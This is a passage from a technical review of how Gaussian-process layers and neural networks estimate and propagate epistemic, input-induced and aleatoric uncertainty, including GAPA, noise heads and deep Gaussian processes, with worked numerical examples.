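The choice depends mainly on how much the function bends over the range of likely inputs. A simple check is to compare the slope m′ at μ with the slopes one standard deviation either side. If they are similar, the first-order formula is adequate for the input-induced part. For a ReLU, the previous table suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the first-order variance is within about 4% of the exact variance if the mean input is at least two standard deviations above zero, and that both variances are close to zero if it is at least two below. A neuron whose mean input is closer to zero needs the exact formula, which takes only slightly more computation.

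The epistemic part needs a separate check, because the posterior variance can change rapidly even where the mean is flat. If s² one standard deviation from μ differs noticeably from s²(μ), the curvature term will probably improve the estimate. With a squared exponential kernel and Gaussian inputs, moment matching is usually the better choice. Most of its computation comes from evaluating one term for every pair of training or inducing points. An SVGP-KAN edge with 20 inducing points needs only 400 terms, but thousands of points would require millions.

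In GAPA, Bergna and colleagues use the first-order formula, although much of what they need has a closed form. GAPA's kernel is squared exponential, so its average posterior variance over Gaussian pre-activations has a closed form for any fixed set of 50 neighbours. The variance of φ also has one when φ is a ReLU. The first-order formula is simpler, works for any differentiable activation function and adds very little computation to running a large network. The benchmark scores for GAPA don't show how much accuracy the approximation loses, because they measure only the final predictions.

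Monte Carlo sampling is the natural choice for unusual input distributions or for functions without closed forms. It can also serve as an occasional check on a faster method. One can run many thousands of draws for a few dozen representative inputs, compare the two methods' estimates of each part of the uncertainty, and use the faster method for everything else if the estimates agree.

### Where the input variance comes from

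All four methods take v as given, and the first-order estimate of the input-induced part is proportional to it. If the assumed standard deviation of a sensor is twice the true one, that estimate will be four times too large, and a more accurate propagation method can't correct this.

The best way to estimate a physical sensor's error variance is usually a calibration test or repeated readings of the same quantity. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers' specifications and historical data as alternatives. The variance implied by a specification such as ±0.5 °C depends on what the limits mean. If every error within them is equally likely, the variance is 0.5²/3 = 0.083. If they cover two standard deviations of a Gaussian error, the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. Repeated readings reveal random errors but not a constant offset, which only a comparison with a more accurate instrument can detect.

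Sometimes an input is the result of a calculation. In Thompson and McCrory's battery example, the network's two inputs are coefficients of an electrical circuit fitted to measurements of each battery, and temperature fluctuations disturb those measurements. Earlier studies of the same data simulated the disturbances, refitted the circuit and described the resulting spread of the coefficients with a joint Gaussian distribution. A joint distribution matters when one disturbance affects several inputs. For example, if a function depends on the difference between two inputs, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, that difference has variance 0.2, but treating the inputs as independent would give 2.

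Without outside information, one can learn v from the data, as NIGP does. This requires a function with both steep and flat stretches and assumes that errors in different inputs are independent. Extra structure can make the estimate more reliable. If the same noisy inputs predict several outcomes, every outcome provides evidence about v. In a time series, each measurement is first an outcome and later an input, so McHutchon and Rasmussen suggest using the same noise variance for both roles.

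The variance must also be in the same units as the layer's input. Software commonly rescales each input to a standard deviation of 1 over the training set, and Lee and colleagues point out that the noise needs the same rescaling. If recorded voltages have a standard deviation of 0.2 V and the sensor error is 0.01 V, the rescaled error is 0.05 and v is 0.0025. Using the original variance of 0.0001 would make the first-order input-induced part 25 times too small.

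## Estimating the aleatoric part

The last term of the exact formula, E_X[σ²(X)], requires the noise variance σ²(x), which is not directly observable. The data only reveal gaps between outcomes and predictions, and a gap can come from noise, a wrong function or a wrong input. Determining how much of the gap is noise requires extra information.

### What identifies noise

Repeated observations at the same input give the best evidence of the noise, because the function has only one value there and so can't account for differences between them. Suppose a hot-wire anemometer shows the same voltage and air temperature five times, while the reference instrument measures wind speeds of 7.8, 8.3, 8.1, 7.6 and 8.2 m/s. Their mean is 8.0, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.34. Dividing by four, one less than the number of readings, gives a noise variance of 0.085.

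The mean of the five readings has a variance of 0.085/5 = 0.017, which is the remaining uncertainty about the function at this input. A sixth reading therefore has a predictive variance of about 0.102, of which 0.017 is epistemic and 0.085 is noise. With 500 readings, the epistemic part would fall to about 0.0002 and the noise would stay at 0.085.

This estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the function, but five readings don't determine a variance precisely. If the noise is Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.70. When the noise is similar everywhere, taking two readings at each of many inputs is more practical. Half the squared difference within each pair estimates the noise variance, and the average over 50 pairs has a standard error of about 20%.

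Repeated readings have the same recorded input, but their true inputs can differ, so their scatter also includes the effect of input errors. If the wind speed changes by 50 m/s per volt and the voltage error has a standard deviation of 0.004 V, input errors contribute (50 × 0.004)² = 0.04 of the 0.085 variance. That leaves 0.045 for the aleatoric part. The readings must also be independent, since five measurements within one gust would vary too little.

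If the instrument's error is known, the remainder can be divided further. The reference instrument in the wind-tunnel example was precise to ±2%, or 0.16 m/s at this speed. If that range covers two standard deviations of random error, the instrument contributes a variance of 0.006 and turbulence contributes the other 0.039. An engineer predicting the actual wind speed should count only the variance from turbulence.

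Most datasets have neither repeated measurements nor a documented instrument error, so estimating the noise requires assuming that the function is smooth. Five single readings at five nearby voltages could come from a flat function with noise or from a rapidly varying function without noise. As Rasmussen and Williams's example showed, the kernel's length scale largely determines whether the model attributes the variation to noise or to the function.

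### One noise variance or a second Gaussian process

The simplest noise model has a single variance σ² for all inputs. Training fits σ² along with the kernel settings. This model suits small datasets and instruments whose errors are similar across their range, because every observation helps to estimate σ².

A constant variance can give good average results while being wrong at almost every input. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.04 for half the inputs and 0.36 for the other half, and the model fits the average, 0.20. If the function is known exactly, the model's 95% intervals contain nearly all outcomes in the low-noise half and 86% in the high-noise half. The overall coverage is 93%, which looks acceptable.

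Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1997), in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, let the noise vary with the input by using one Gaussian process for the function and a second for the logarithm of the noise level. The logarithm keeps the variance positive, since a Gaussian process can take negative values. The model assumes that both the function and its noise level change smoothly with the input. The posterior no longer has a closed form, so Goldberg and colleagues sampled from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates samples through a long sequence of random steps. On synthetic data, the estimated noise variance was close to the true one.

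Ju includes the same idea in the SVGP-KAN but replaces posterior sampling with variational training, which fits the function and the noise together and scales to larger datasets. Ju describes this as a natural separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but the separation still depends on the two kernels. A patch of large errors could come from high noise or from a feature that the function's kernel is too smooth to follow, like the steep edges in the square-wave experiment.

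The second process also has its own uncertainty, and the law of total variance counts the effect of that uncertainty as aleatoric. Suppose the logarithm of the noise variance has a Gaussian distribution with mean log 0.1 and variance 1. The average noise variance is then 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.165, and all of it is counted as aleatoric, even though the extra 0.065 comes from not knowing the noise level. Far from the data, the second process returns to its prior, so the aleatoric part there reflects the modeller's assumptions.

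### A noise head on a frozen network

A noise head is cheaper when a trained network already exists. For regression, Bergna and colleagues add a small network h to GAPA that takes the frozen network's hidden features and returns

σ²_ale(x) = log(1 + exp(h(x))) + 10⁻⁶

The logarithm keeps the variance positive, and the small constant prevents division by almost zero. The total is

σ²_tot(x) = σ²_epi(x) + σ²_ale(x)

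where σ²_epi is the variance that GAPA supplies at the output. Training changes only the weights of h, to minimise

loss = (1/N) Σₙ [ (yₙ − μₙ)² / (2σ²_tot(xₙ)) + ½ log(2πσ²_tot(xₙ)) ]

where yₙ is the observed outcome and μₙ is the frozen network's prediction. The first term penalises variances that are too small for the errors, and the second penalises variances that are too large.

Among inputs with similar features, the loss is lowest when the total variance equals the average squared error. If that average is 4 and GAPA supplies a variance of 1, the best value for the noise head is 3. If GAPA supplies 3, the best value is 1, so the head offsets errors in the other parts. If GAPA supplies more than 4, the best value is the head's minimum.

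This subtraction is correct for outcomes that the network has not seen, but not for the outcomes used to train it. Take the Gaussian process with a single training point, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. For a new outcome at the training input, the squared error averages 0.19, which is the noise plus the posterior variance of 0.09. For the training outcome, it averages only 0.009, because the fit has moved towards that outcome. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.009 would suggest that there is no noise. The effect is small when the dataset is large compared with the network's flexibility. Otherwise, the head should be trained on held-out data.

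A noise head suits large datasets and networks that users don't want to retrain. Its main weakness is that this small network can output almost any positive number on inputs unlike the training data, whereas the second Gaussian process at least returns to a chosen prior.

In classification, Bergna and colleagues set the noise term to zero. They still treat the labels as uncertain, but the classifier's probabilities already describe the variation in the outcome, so noise in the scores would represent it a second time. For example, if a class has probability 0.7, the variable that is 1 when the class occurs and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the language model, they measure aleatoric uncertainty by the average entropy that they subtract to get the epistemic score.

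### Randomness as an extra input

All of these noise models add a Gaussian error to the function's value. A Gaussian describes the noise poorly if the wind speed at a given voltage is usually near either 4 or 8 m/s. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance would be centred on 6 m/s, where hardly any outcomes occur.

Salimbeni and colleagues handle such cases with a latent-variable layer. For each data point, the layer draws a number w from a standard Gaussian and attaches it to the input, so that x becomes the pair [x, w]. Gaussian-process layers then transform the pair. With two of them, the model is

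y = f(g([x, w])) + ε

Each data point has its own independent draw of w, even when two points have the same x. All points share the functions f and g, so more data reduces the uncertainty about them. The model can therefore represent randomness and uncertainty about the function in different layers. Earlier deep Gaussian processes added w to a layer's output, as in f(g(x) + w). When w is an extra input instead, its effect can differ at every x, and the later layers can turn it into skewed or multi-peaked noise.

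One can estimate the two variances by drawing a set of plausible functions and, for each function, many values of the latent input w. The aleatoric part is the variance over w, averaged across functions, plus the variance of ε. The epistemic part is the variance of the functions' mean predictions. Because the variance over w is taken within each function, the interaction between the function and the latent input counts as aleatoric, as in Depeweg's network.

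Salimbeni and colleagues compared models with and without the latent layer on 41 datasets. The scores below are average test log-likelihoods (higher is better). For the latent models, the scores are from the more accurate of the two training methods they used.

| Model | Power | Kin40k | Median gain over one GP layer, all 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GP layer | −0.65 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Three GP layers | −0.80 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
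| Latent variable and one GP layer | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Latent variable and three GP layers | −0.11 | 1.27 | 0.32 |

On Power, extra layers didn't help without a latent variable, which suggests that the outcomes vary in a non-Gaussian way. On Kin40k, nearly all the gain came from depth, which suggests a complicated function with simple noise. These scores are good evidence that the latent layer improves the predicted distributions but, like GAPA's regression scores, they don't test whether the estimated size of each part of the uncertainty is right.

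The method has practical drawbacks. Predictions require sampling, and Salimbeni and colleagues note that the latent variables are hard to interpret because their effect is entangled with the functions above them. Training can also fail badly. On one dataset, the model with a latent variable and two GP layers scored −64 with standard variational training. It scored 2.37 with their improved method, which averages several weighted draws of w for each data point.

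### A fitted noise variance in noiseless data

A noise model can learn a nonzero variance even when the data contain no noise. Tangsali and colleagues trained on deterministic simulations, so the true aleatoric variance is zero, but their noise head learned a large variance, which they call model discrepancy.

The main experiment predicts air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars. Tangsali and colleagues trained on 3,252 cars with fastback bodies and tested on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates. They compared three methods:

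- a Gaussian-process output layer with a noise head, both using the same learned features
- an ensemble of five separately trained networks
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and measures the spread over 20 predictions.

The ensemble and dropout had no noise term. These are the results for the new fastbacks before any correction:

| Method | Epistemic standard deviation | Total standard deviation | Typical error relative to the predicted standard deviation | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
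|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with noise head | 0.89 | 9.35 | 1.25 | 90% |
| Ensemble | 5.23 | 5.23 | 3.05 | 68% |
| Dropout | 3.09 | 3.09 | 4.27 | 51% |

The Gaussian process had by far the most realistic intervals, but its epistemic standard deviation was only 9.6% of the total, or roughly 1% in terms of variance. Tangsali and colleagues therefore attribute the good intervals to the noise head. The epistemic part may be small because the training objective treats thousands of points on each car as independent observations. Neighbouring points carry much of the same information, so the model may underestimate the uncertainty in the function it learns.

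The discrepancy term helped predict errors. Within each fastback, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.73 for total uncertainty and 0.61 for the epistemic part alone. The term was less reliable on estates, which were unfamiliar cars. After Tangsali and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty on a separate set of fastbacks, all three methods had close to 95% coverage on new fastbacks. On estates, coverage was 91% for the Gaussian process, 93% for dropout and 95% for the ensemble. The Gaussian process's pressure errors were 24% larger on estates than on fastbacks, but its predicted standard deviation was only 4% larger.

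The split had mixed results on two further datasets. For airflow around wing sections at angles outside the training range, the epistemic part separated unfamiliar from familiar cases better than the total did (AUROC 0.91 versus 0.85), but errors were about 4.7 times as large as the rescaled total implied. For simulated car crashes, the epistemic part had a rank correlation of −0.10 with the error, compared with 0.21 for the total. Two of the seven test crashes had errors 3.5 times as large as the others, yet their predicted uncertainty was about the same. With so few test crashes, the crash figures are less certain than those for the cars.

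Calling discrepancy "noise" could lead an engineer to conclude that neither more simulations nor a better network would improve the predictions, when a better network might remove much of the error. Treating correlated discrepancy as independent noise can also make the estimate of a car's total drag look too certain. For the ensemble, keeping the correlations between points changed the estimated standard deviation of the drag by a factor of 15 to 22.

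### Bounding the aleatoric part

Some models give predictions but no access to the plausible functions behind them. A language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt is one case. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, obtain an upper limit on the aleatoric part of such a model:

1. They choose an extra input z and let the model predict its outcome u.
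2. They add the imagined pair (z, u) to the examples and record the variance of the new prediction at the input of interest.
3. They average this variance over the possible values of u.
4. They try several values of z and keep the lowest average.

Extra data can reduce uncertainty about the function but not the noise. The average remaining variance is therefore at least as large as the aleatoric part for any choice of z. Subtracting this remaining variance from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

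For a Gaussian process, the calculation has a closed form. If z is the input of interest itself, the limit on the aleatoric part is

σ² + s²σ²/(s² + σ²)

where s² is the posterior variance before the imagined observation. The second term is the uncertainty about the function that one more observation would leave. It is always smaller than σ², so the limit is less than twice the true noise variance. The single training point, with a noise variance of 0.10, gives:

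| Distance from the training point | Upper limit on the aleatoric part | True epistemic part | Lower limit on the epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| one length scale | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| three length scales | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Jayasekera and colleagues point out that the epistemic estimate is good close to the data, where s² is small. Its absolute error is small there, but its relative error is largest. The lower limit equals the true epistemic part multiplied by s²/(s² + σ²), so it is less than half of the true value wherever s² is smaller than the noise variance σ². More imagined observations tighten the limit. Ten imagined observations at the same input would lower the last value in the aleatoric column from 0.19 to 0.11.

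The limit depends on the model's assumed noise. In the Gaussian-process case, σ² is an input to the calculation, so a wrong value gives a wrong limit. The proof also requires the model to update its predictions consistently, as a Bayesian model would. Language models do this only approximately, since the order of the examples can change their answers. Jayasekera and colleagues average over several orders and reject any z that shifts the original prediction too much, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee consistency.

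They tested the split on a game in which a language model repeatedly chooses between five buttons with unknown success rates. The algorithm favours buttons with uncertain rewards to learn about them, so using the total variance can waste choices on buttons that are merely noisy. Loss was measured per choice, relative to always pressing the best button. In the version with the highest success rates and the weaker of two preferences for exploring, using the epistemic estimate instead of the total variance cut the average loss in the worst 30% of runs from 0.199 to 0.092. With slightly lower success rates, the total variance had the lower average loss over all runs, 0.035 against 0.068. In a separate test of detecting questions from an unfamiliar dataset, the epistemic estimate did better than the total variance in four of six pairings of datasets.

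## Carrying the parts through several layers to the output

In a deep network, much of the uncertainty in a prediction may arise several layers before the output. Carrying it forward requires a rule for each kind of layer. The usual rules take little compute, but they change what the parts' labels mean and leave out the correlations between neurons.

### A neuron in a stacked layer

When several layers of a frozen network contain GAPA's Gaussian processes, Bergna and colleagues calculate the variance of neuron i in each of those layers as

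variance of neuron i ≈ sᵢ²(μ) + φ′(μᵢ)² vᵢ + σᵢ²

Here μ is the vector of the layer's mean pre-activations, vᵢ is the variance of neuron i's pre-activation and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The first term is the local posterior variance, calculated from the 50 inducing points closest to μ. The second is the first-order input term, and the third is a noise variance.

Bergna and colleagues label the three terms epistemic, input uncertainty and aleatoric. The input uncertainty term depends on vᵢ, the variance of the layer's inputs. In their experiments the network's own inputs are exact and the hidden layers have no noise, so vᵢ is zero in the first GAPA layer and consists entirely of epistemic variance from earlier layers in every later one. The label "input uncertainty" therefore covers any variance that enters through a layer's inputs, whatever caused it.

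Ju uses the same labels for the SVGP-KAN. A neuron's variance is the sum, over its incoming edges, of the average posterior variance and the variance of the posterior mean. Ju calls the first term epistemic and attributes the second to stochastic inputs. Beyond the first layer, the inputs are random partly because the earlier edge functions are uncertain.

### Labels by location and labels by origin

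A small example shows how much the labels can differ. Suppose a network with two one-neuron GAPA layers predicts wind speed from a rescaled voltage that has an error variance of 0.02. The first layer's weight and activation slope multiply to 2, so the voltage error contributes a variance of 2² × 0.02 = 0.08 to that layer's output. The layer's own function adds an epistemic variance of 0.04.

In the second layer, the squared product of weight and slope is 0.7, so the 0.08 becomes 0.056 and the 0.04 becomes 0.028. The layer then adds its own epistemic variance of 0.04, and the noise head adds 0.10.

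| Stage | From the voltage | From the first layer's function | From the second layer's function | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 0.080 | 0.040 | | | 0.120 |
| After the second layer | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.040 | | 0.124 |
| With the noise head | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.224 |

The formula for the final layer combines the first two columns into one input term of 0.084. Labels by origin instead put the 0.028 with the other epistemic variance:

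| Label | Epistemic | Input-induced | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location in the final layer | 0.040 (17.9%) | 0.084 (37.5%) | 0.100 (44.6%) |
| By origin | 0.068 (30.4%) | 0.056 (25.0%) | 0.100 (44.6%) |

An engineer deciding what to buy needs the second row. A perfect voltmeter would lower the variance by 0.056, which would reduce the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.41. Someone who read the location labels as causes would expect the standard deviation to fall to 0.37. They would also underestimate the benefit of more training data, which could lower the variance by up to 0.068.

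For regression, Bergna and colleagues label the total in a third way, counting all the variance that GAPA supplies at the output as epistemic. This agrees with the labels by origin as long as the network's inputs are exact. Feeding the voltage error into the same formula would make the epistemic part 0.124, or 55% of the total. So the epistemic share of the same prediction could be 18%, 30% or 55%, depending on the labelling, with no change in the total.

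### Keeping a separate variance for each origin

To label variance by origin, the program stores a separate variance for each neuron and each origin, such as raw input, hidden functions and noise. At each layer it multiplies all of them by the same squared weights and squared slopes, then adds the layer's new variance to the stored variance for the matching origin. The search for nearby inducing points, which takes more computation, still happens only once per layer.

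The parts add up exactly to the total propagated variance because the first-order rules are linear in the variances. The slopes depend only on the mean pre-activations, which in GAPA are those of the original network regardless of the variances. Doubling the voltage variance in the example therefore doubles its contribution to the output variance and doesn't change the other contributions.

More accurate rules don't have this property. For example, a ReLU might have a mean input of −0.5 and two independent sources of error, each with a variance of 0.5. The exact formula gives an output variance of 0.060 for either source alone and 0.171 for both together, which is 0.051 more than the sum of the separate variances. The extra variance exists because errors from both sources can combine to push the input above zero. It belongs to neither source alone, like the interaction term between an uncertain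 slope and an uncertain input. A program could divide it in proportion to the incoming variances or report it separately, but either choice is a convention.

Averaging the posterior variance creates a similar problem. In the SVGP-KAN, a later layer's epistemic term is the posterior variance averaged over the layer's uncertain inputs, so a noisier sensor can change it. GAPA avoids this by evaluating the posterior variance only at the mean input, which keeps the parts separate but ignores the interactions between them.

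### Correlations between neurons

The weights between two activation functions form a linear layer, z = Wh + b. If Σ is the full covariance matrix of h, the covariance matrix of z is exactly WΣWᵀ. Bergna and colleagues gave this rule in the 2025 version of GAPA, which placed Gaussian processes only in the first layer. The 2026 version keeps only the variances:

variance of zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² × variance of hⱼ

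This is the diagonal approximation. It is correct if the errors in the incoming activations are uncorrelated. For two inputs, the missing term is 2w₁w₂ times their covariance. If both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the results are:

| Weights | True variance | Diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 2 |

The approximation is ten times too large when the weights have opposite signs, because the shared error cancels, and little more than half the true value when they have the same sign, because the shared error adds up.

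The average of 0.2 and 3.8 is 2, so the approximation would be right on average if the signs of the weights were random. But as *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* points out, the weights of a trained network are not random. Small correlations also matter when a neuron sums many inputs with the same sign. If a neuron averages 200 activations with variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.1, the true variance is about 0.10, while the diagonal approximation gives 0.005.

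Later layers can introduce correlations even if the outputs of the first GP layer are uncorrelated. If z₁ = h₁ + h₂ and z₂ = h₁ + h₃, both contain the error in h₁, and with equal variances their correlation is 0.5. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) derives the covariance between pre-activations for networks with uncertain weights, then drops it to save computing time. Residual connections also create correlations because they add a block's input to its output. If the block has a slope of 1, an input error with variance v reaches the sum twice and produces a variance of 4v. Treating the two paths as independent gives 2v.

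Bergna and colleagues use the diagonal approximation because full matrices need too much memory and computation. For a layer with 3,072 neurons, the width of the language model in their experiments, the full covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, while the diagonal approximation keeps only the 3,072 variances. Deterministic variational inference (DVI) is a method that passes means and covariances through a network with uncertain weights. Its computation grows with the cube of the layer's width if it keeps all covariances, but only in proportion to the width if it drops them, according to *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026).

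Some GAPA benchmarks include GAPA-Full, a version that, judging by its name, keeps the covariances. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.941 to 0.990 with predictive entropy as the score. With the score designed to isolate the epistemic part, it rose only from 0.993 to 0.997. The gains on MNIST were less than 0.01 for both scores, and the NLL barely changed on either dataset. Testing took 8.9 seconds instead of about 2. These networks had layers of only 200 neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how much a much wider network would lose by dropping the covariances.

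Keeping every covariance doesn't make the propagated distribution correct either. Thompson and colleagues note that DVI's errors compound with depth. Its predicted distribution is noticeably distorted after five layers, and its benchmark results are competitive only with one or two layers. They also trained a small network on 30 noisy points from a sine curve, with a gap in the middle. DVI agreed with Monte Carlo sampling from the same network near the data, but its 99% intervals were too narrow in the gap, because the true distribution had heavier tails than the Gaussian that DVI assumes. The epistemic part matters most in such gaps, so agreement near the data is weak evidence that a propagation rule works.

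For a network with few outputs, there is a way to include the correlations without storing a matrix. GAPA assumes that the local errors of different neurons are independent. Under the first-order rules, the output error is then a sum of these local errors, each multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that neuron. Its variance is

Σ (slope of the output with respect to the neuron)² × local variance of the neuron

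where the sum covers every neuron in every GAPA layer. Grouping the terms by source also gives the variance by origin. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating slopes in a network, supplies all of them in one backward pass per output. Bergna and colleagues designed GAPA to work without backpropagation, and a language model with a separate output for every possible word would need too many passes. For a regression network with one output the extra cost is small.

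Bergna and colleagues tested GAPA in an image-segmentation network that labels every pixel as pet, outline or background. They attached it to a 64-number summary of each image inside the network, and the remaining layers carried the 64 variances to 49,152 outputs, three scores for each of 128 × 128 pixels. In the three examples they show, the resulting uncertainty maps highlight the areas the network mislabelled, but the paper reports no numerical measure of this agreement. Because all the pixel errors derive from the same 64 sources, neighbouring errors are probably strongly correlated. As with a car's total drag, the separate variances would be a poor basis for an error bar on the pet's total area.

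### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need two more rules. For each position in a text, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from that position and earlier ones. The attention weights add up to 1, and the network calculates them by comparing two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys.

Bergna and colleagues treat the attention weights as exact. If aₛ is the weight on position s, the output variance is then

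Σₛ aₛ² × variance of the value at s

They also derived a version with uncertain weights, which adds two terms for each position: the weight's variance times the squared value, and the weight's variance times the value's variance. They rejected it partly because it is much slower. They also found that variances could grow quickly with the number of layers, since the uncertainty in the weights multiplies the uncertainty in the values. Full covariances could correct this, but they would be too large to compute.

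Part of that growth is an artefact of treating the weights as independent. Suppose two positions both have a value of exactly 10, and each attention weight is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights must add up to 1, so the output is always 10 and its variance is zero. The version with uncertain weights gives a variance of 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2.

Treating the attention weights as exact avoids this error but ignores uncertainty about which positions matter. If the two values are +1 and −1, the same uncertainty in the weights gives the output a variance of 0.04, but GAPA's rule gives zero. The rule also assumes that errors at different positions are independent, so with equal weights on 96 positions (the length of the passages whose activations Bergna and colleagues stored), it divides the variance by 96. A Gaussian process assigns correlated errors to similar inputs, so when many positions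 have similar activations, the true reduction is much smaller.

RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides each feature by the root mean square of all features at that position and multiplies it by a learned constant γ. The rule for its variance is

output variance = γ² × input variance / s²

where s² is the average over all features of the squared mean plus the variance, with a small constant added for stability. This treats the divisor as a fixed number. If the same error scaled every feature up or down together, the division would remove it completely, but the rule would still pass it on.

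Because s² includes the variance, the rule also limits how large the variance can grow. If the squared means average 1 and γ is 1, an average input variance of 9 becomes 0.90 and one of 99 becomes 0.99. This keeps variances manageable in a deep network, but very different levels of uncertainty produce almost the same output.

The limit also affects the separate accounts for each origin. Suppose the average variance of 9 consists of 3 from the raw input and 6 from earlier functions. After normalisation the accounts are 0.3 and 0.6. If more data removed the 6, s² would fall from 10 to 4 and the input account would rise to 0.75. The total would then drop by only 0.15, not by the 0.6 in the epistemic account. The accounts still add up, but each one no longer equals the variance that its remedy would remove.

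The language-model results are only a weak test of these rules, because in the main comparisons Bergna and colleagues placed GAPA in one late block, number 27, where the variance had few layers left to cross. Detection of unfamiliar text was generally better with GAPA in later blocks than in earlier ones, though it dropped noticeably in the middle of the network.

### How many layers should have a Gaussian process

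Bergna and colleagues tested different placements in a network with four possible positions, using 55,000 inducing points. The table shows some of the results. The AUROC uses the entropy of the prediction as the uncertainty score.

| Layers with GAPA | MNIST NLL | MNIST AUROC | Fashion-MNIST NLL | Fashion-MNIST AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.068 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.901 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.072 | 0.936 | 0.312 | 0.924 |
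| 4 only | 0.117 | 0.951 | 0.353 | 0.973 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.134 | 0.953 | 0.372 | 0.973 |
| All four | 0.142 | 0.953 | 0.384 | 0.974 |

Adding the first three layers to the last one raised the NLL on MNIST from 0.117 to 0.142 and barely improved the detection of unfamiliar images. In this kind of network, another GP layer can only add variance at the output, and the extra variance made predictions on familiar images less confident than their accuracy justified. Detection barely improved because the last layer had already largely determined the ranking of the uncertainty scores.

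Double counting is a likely reason, because each layer measures how far the same image lies from the same training images. An image that looks unusual in the third layer will often look unusual in the fourth, but the propagation rule adds the two variances as if they were separate sources of error. One GP layer near the output ranks inputs about as well as four. But the third layer alone gave the best NLL on both datasets, so the best placement depends on whether the user needs a ranking or reliable probabilities.

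### Collapse and leakage in trained layers

GAPA's hidden variances can be too large because they are never compared with outcomes. Deep Gaussian processes learn every layer from the outcomes, and training can make their hidden variances far too small.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues traced this to a common simplification that treats the layers' functions as independent of one another. They illustrated it with three layers, each of which either keeps its input or reverses its sign. If the output equals the input in the data, then either zero or two layers must reverse the sign. Several combinations fit, but in each one the first two layers determine what the third must do. A model with independent layers can't represent that dependence, so it can fit the data every time only by using a single combination, with no uncertainty about any layer.

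The same happens with smooth functions. In a model with independent layers, each layer's variance acts as input noise for the next and generally raises the output variance. If the observed outcomes contain little noise, training penalises this output variance, and the easiest way to remove it is to make the hidden layers nearly deterministic.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues fitted a two-layer model to a small noise-free dataset in three ways. These are the variances of the two layers at an input of zero for the methods with the smallest and largest values:

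| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
| Dependent layers (each layer's inducing outputs serve as the next layer's inducing inputs) | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Allowing dependence raised the first layer's variance about a thousandfold, but the complete model still fitted the data. The lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which training maximises, rose from 13 to 36.

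The collapse may do little harm if someone only needs predictions near the data. Many combinations of layers produce the same output there, so the output can be certain even if the individual layers are not. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues concede a similar point. But the collapse does affect how the uncertainty is labelled, because a collapsed layer passes on almost no variance. The later layers' input terms are then close to zero, even though the data don't determine what the earlier layers compute. A large hidden variance isn't always epistemic either, because layers can keep their variance by absorbing some of the observation noise when the outcomes are noisy.

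Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *NeuroPareto*, which uses deep Gaussian processes to predict test results in a search for good engineering designs when each test is expensive. If each layer has its own noise variance, an error in one layer's variance distorts the next layer's inputs and biases that layer's variance too. They call this "epistemic–aleatoric leakage".

In the two-layer wind example, suppose training gives the first layer a spurious noise variance of 0.05. The second layer multiplies it by 0.7, so 0.035 reaches the output. If training also lowers the output noise from 0.10 to 0.065, the total remains 0.224, so no score based on the total would change. But if the parts are labelled by location, the aleatoric share falls from 45% to 29% and the input share rises from 37.5% to 53%.

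Fu and colleagues fit the noise variances of all layers together and penalise large values in the early ones. They also let the noise vary with the input, and keep the noise model fixed at first so that it can't absorb errors that the function should explain. On a design problem with 100 variables, their model scored 0.873 for the quality of the designs it found, compared with 0.818 for a simpler Gaussian process with constant noise. This suggests that the richer model helps the search, but it is weaker evidence about leakage because the two models differ in depth as well as in their treatment of noise. The standard version of the test problem has no noise. Fu and colleagues report that the aleatoric part grows where the function curves sharply, which in a noise-free problem would point to errors in the fitted function.

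### From variances to entropies at a classifier's output

A regression network can report the three parts of its uncertainty directly, since its output is the quantity of interest. A classifier's last layer produces logits, and a variance of 2 in a logit has no direct meaning for the user. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, after which uncertainty is usually measured with entropies.

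For the language model, Bergna and colleagues take the means and variances of the logits for the 512 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). They draw 512 random sets of logits from independent Gaussians with those means and variances, and convert each set into probabilities. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual sets is the aleatoric part. The total minus the aleatoric part is the epistemic score from the test on web pages.

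The sampling happens after the last layer, so the network still runs only once. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and two equally likely draws give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average probability is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.611. The individual entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509. The epistemic part is the difference, 0.102.

Only two parts remain, an aleatoric part that comes from the classifier's probabilities and an epistemic part that includes everything that made the logits uncertain. If the logit variance included sensor noise, that noise would count as epistemic too. Even with exact inputs, entropies may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well.

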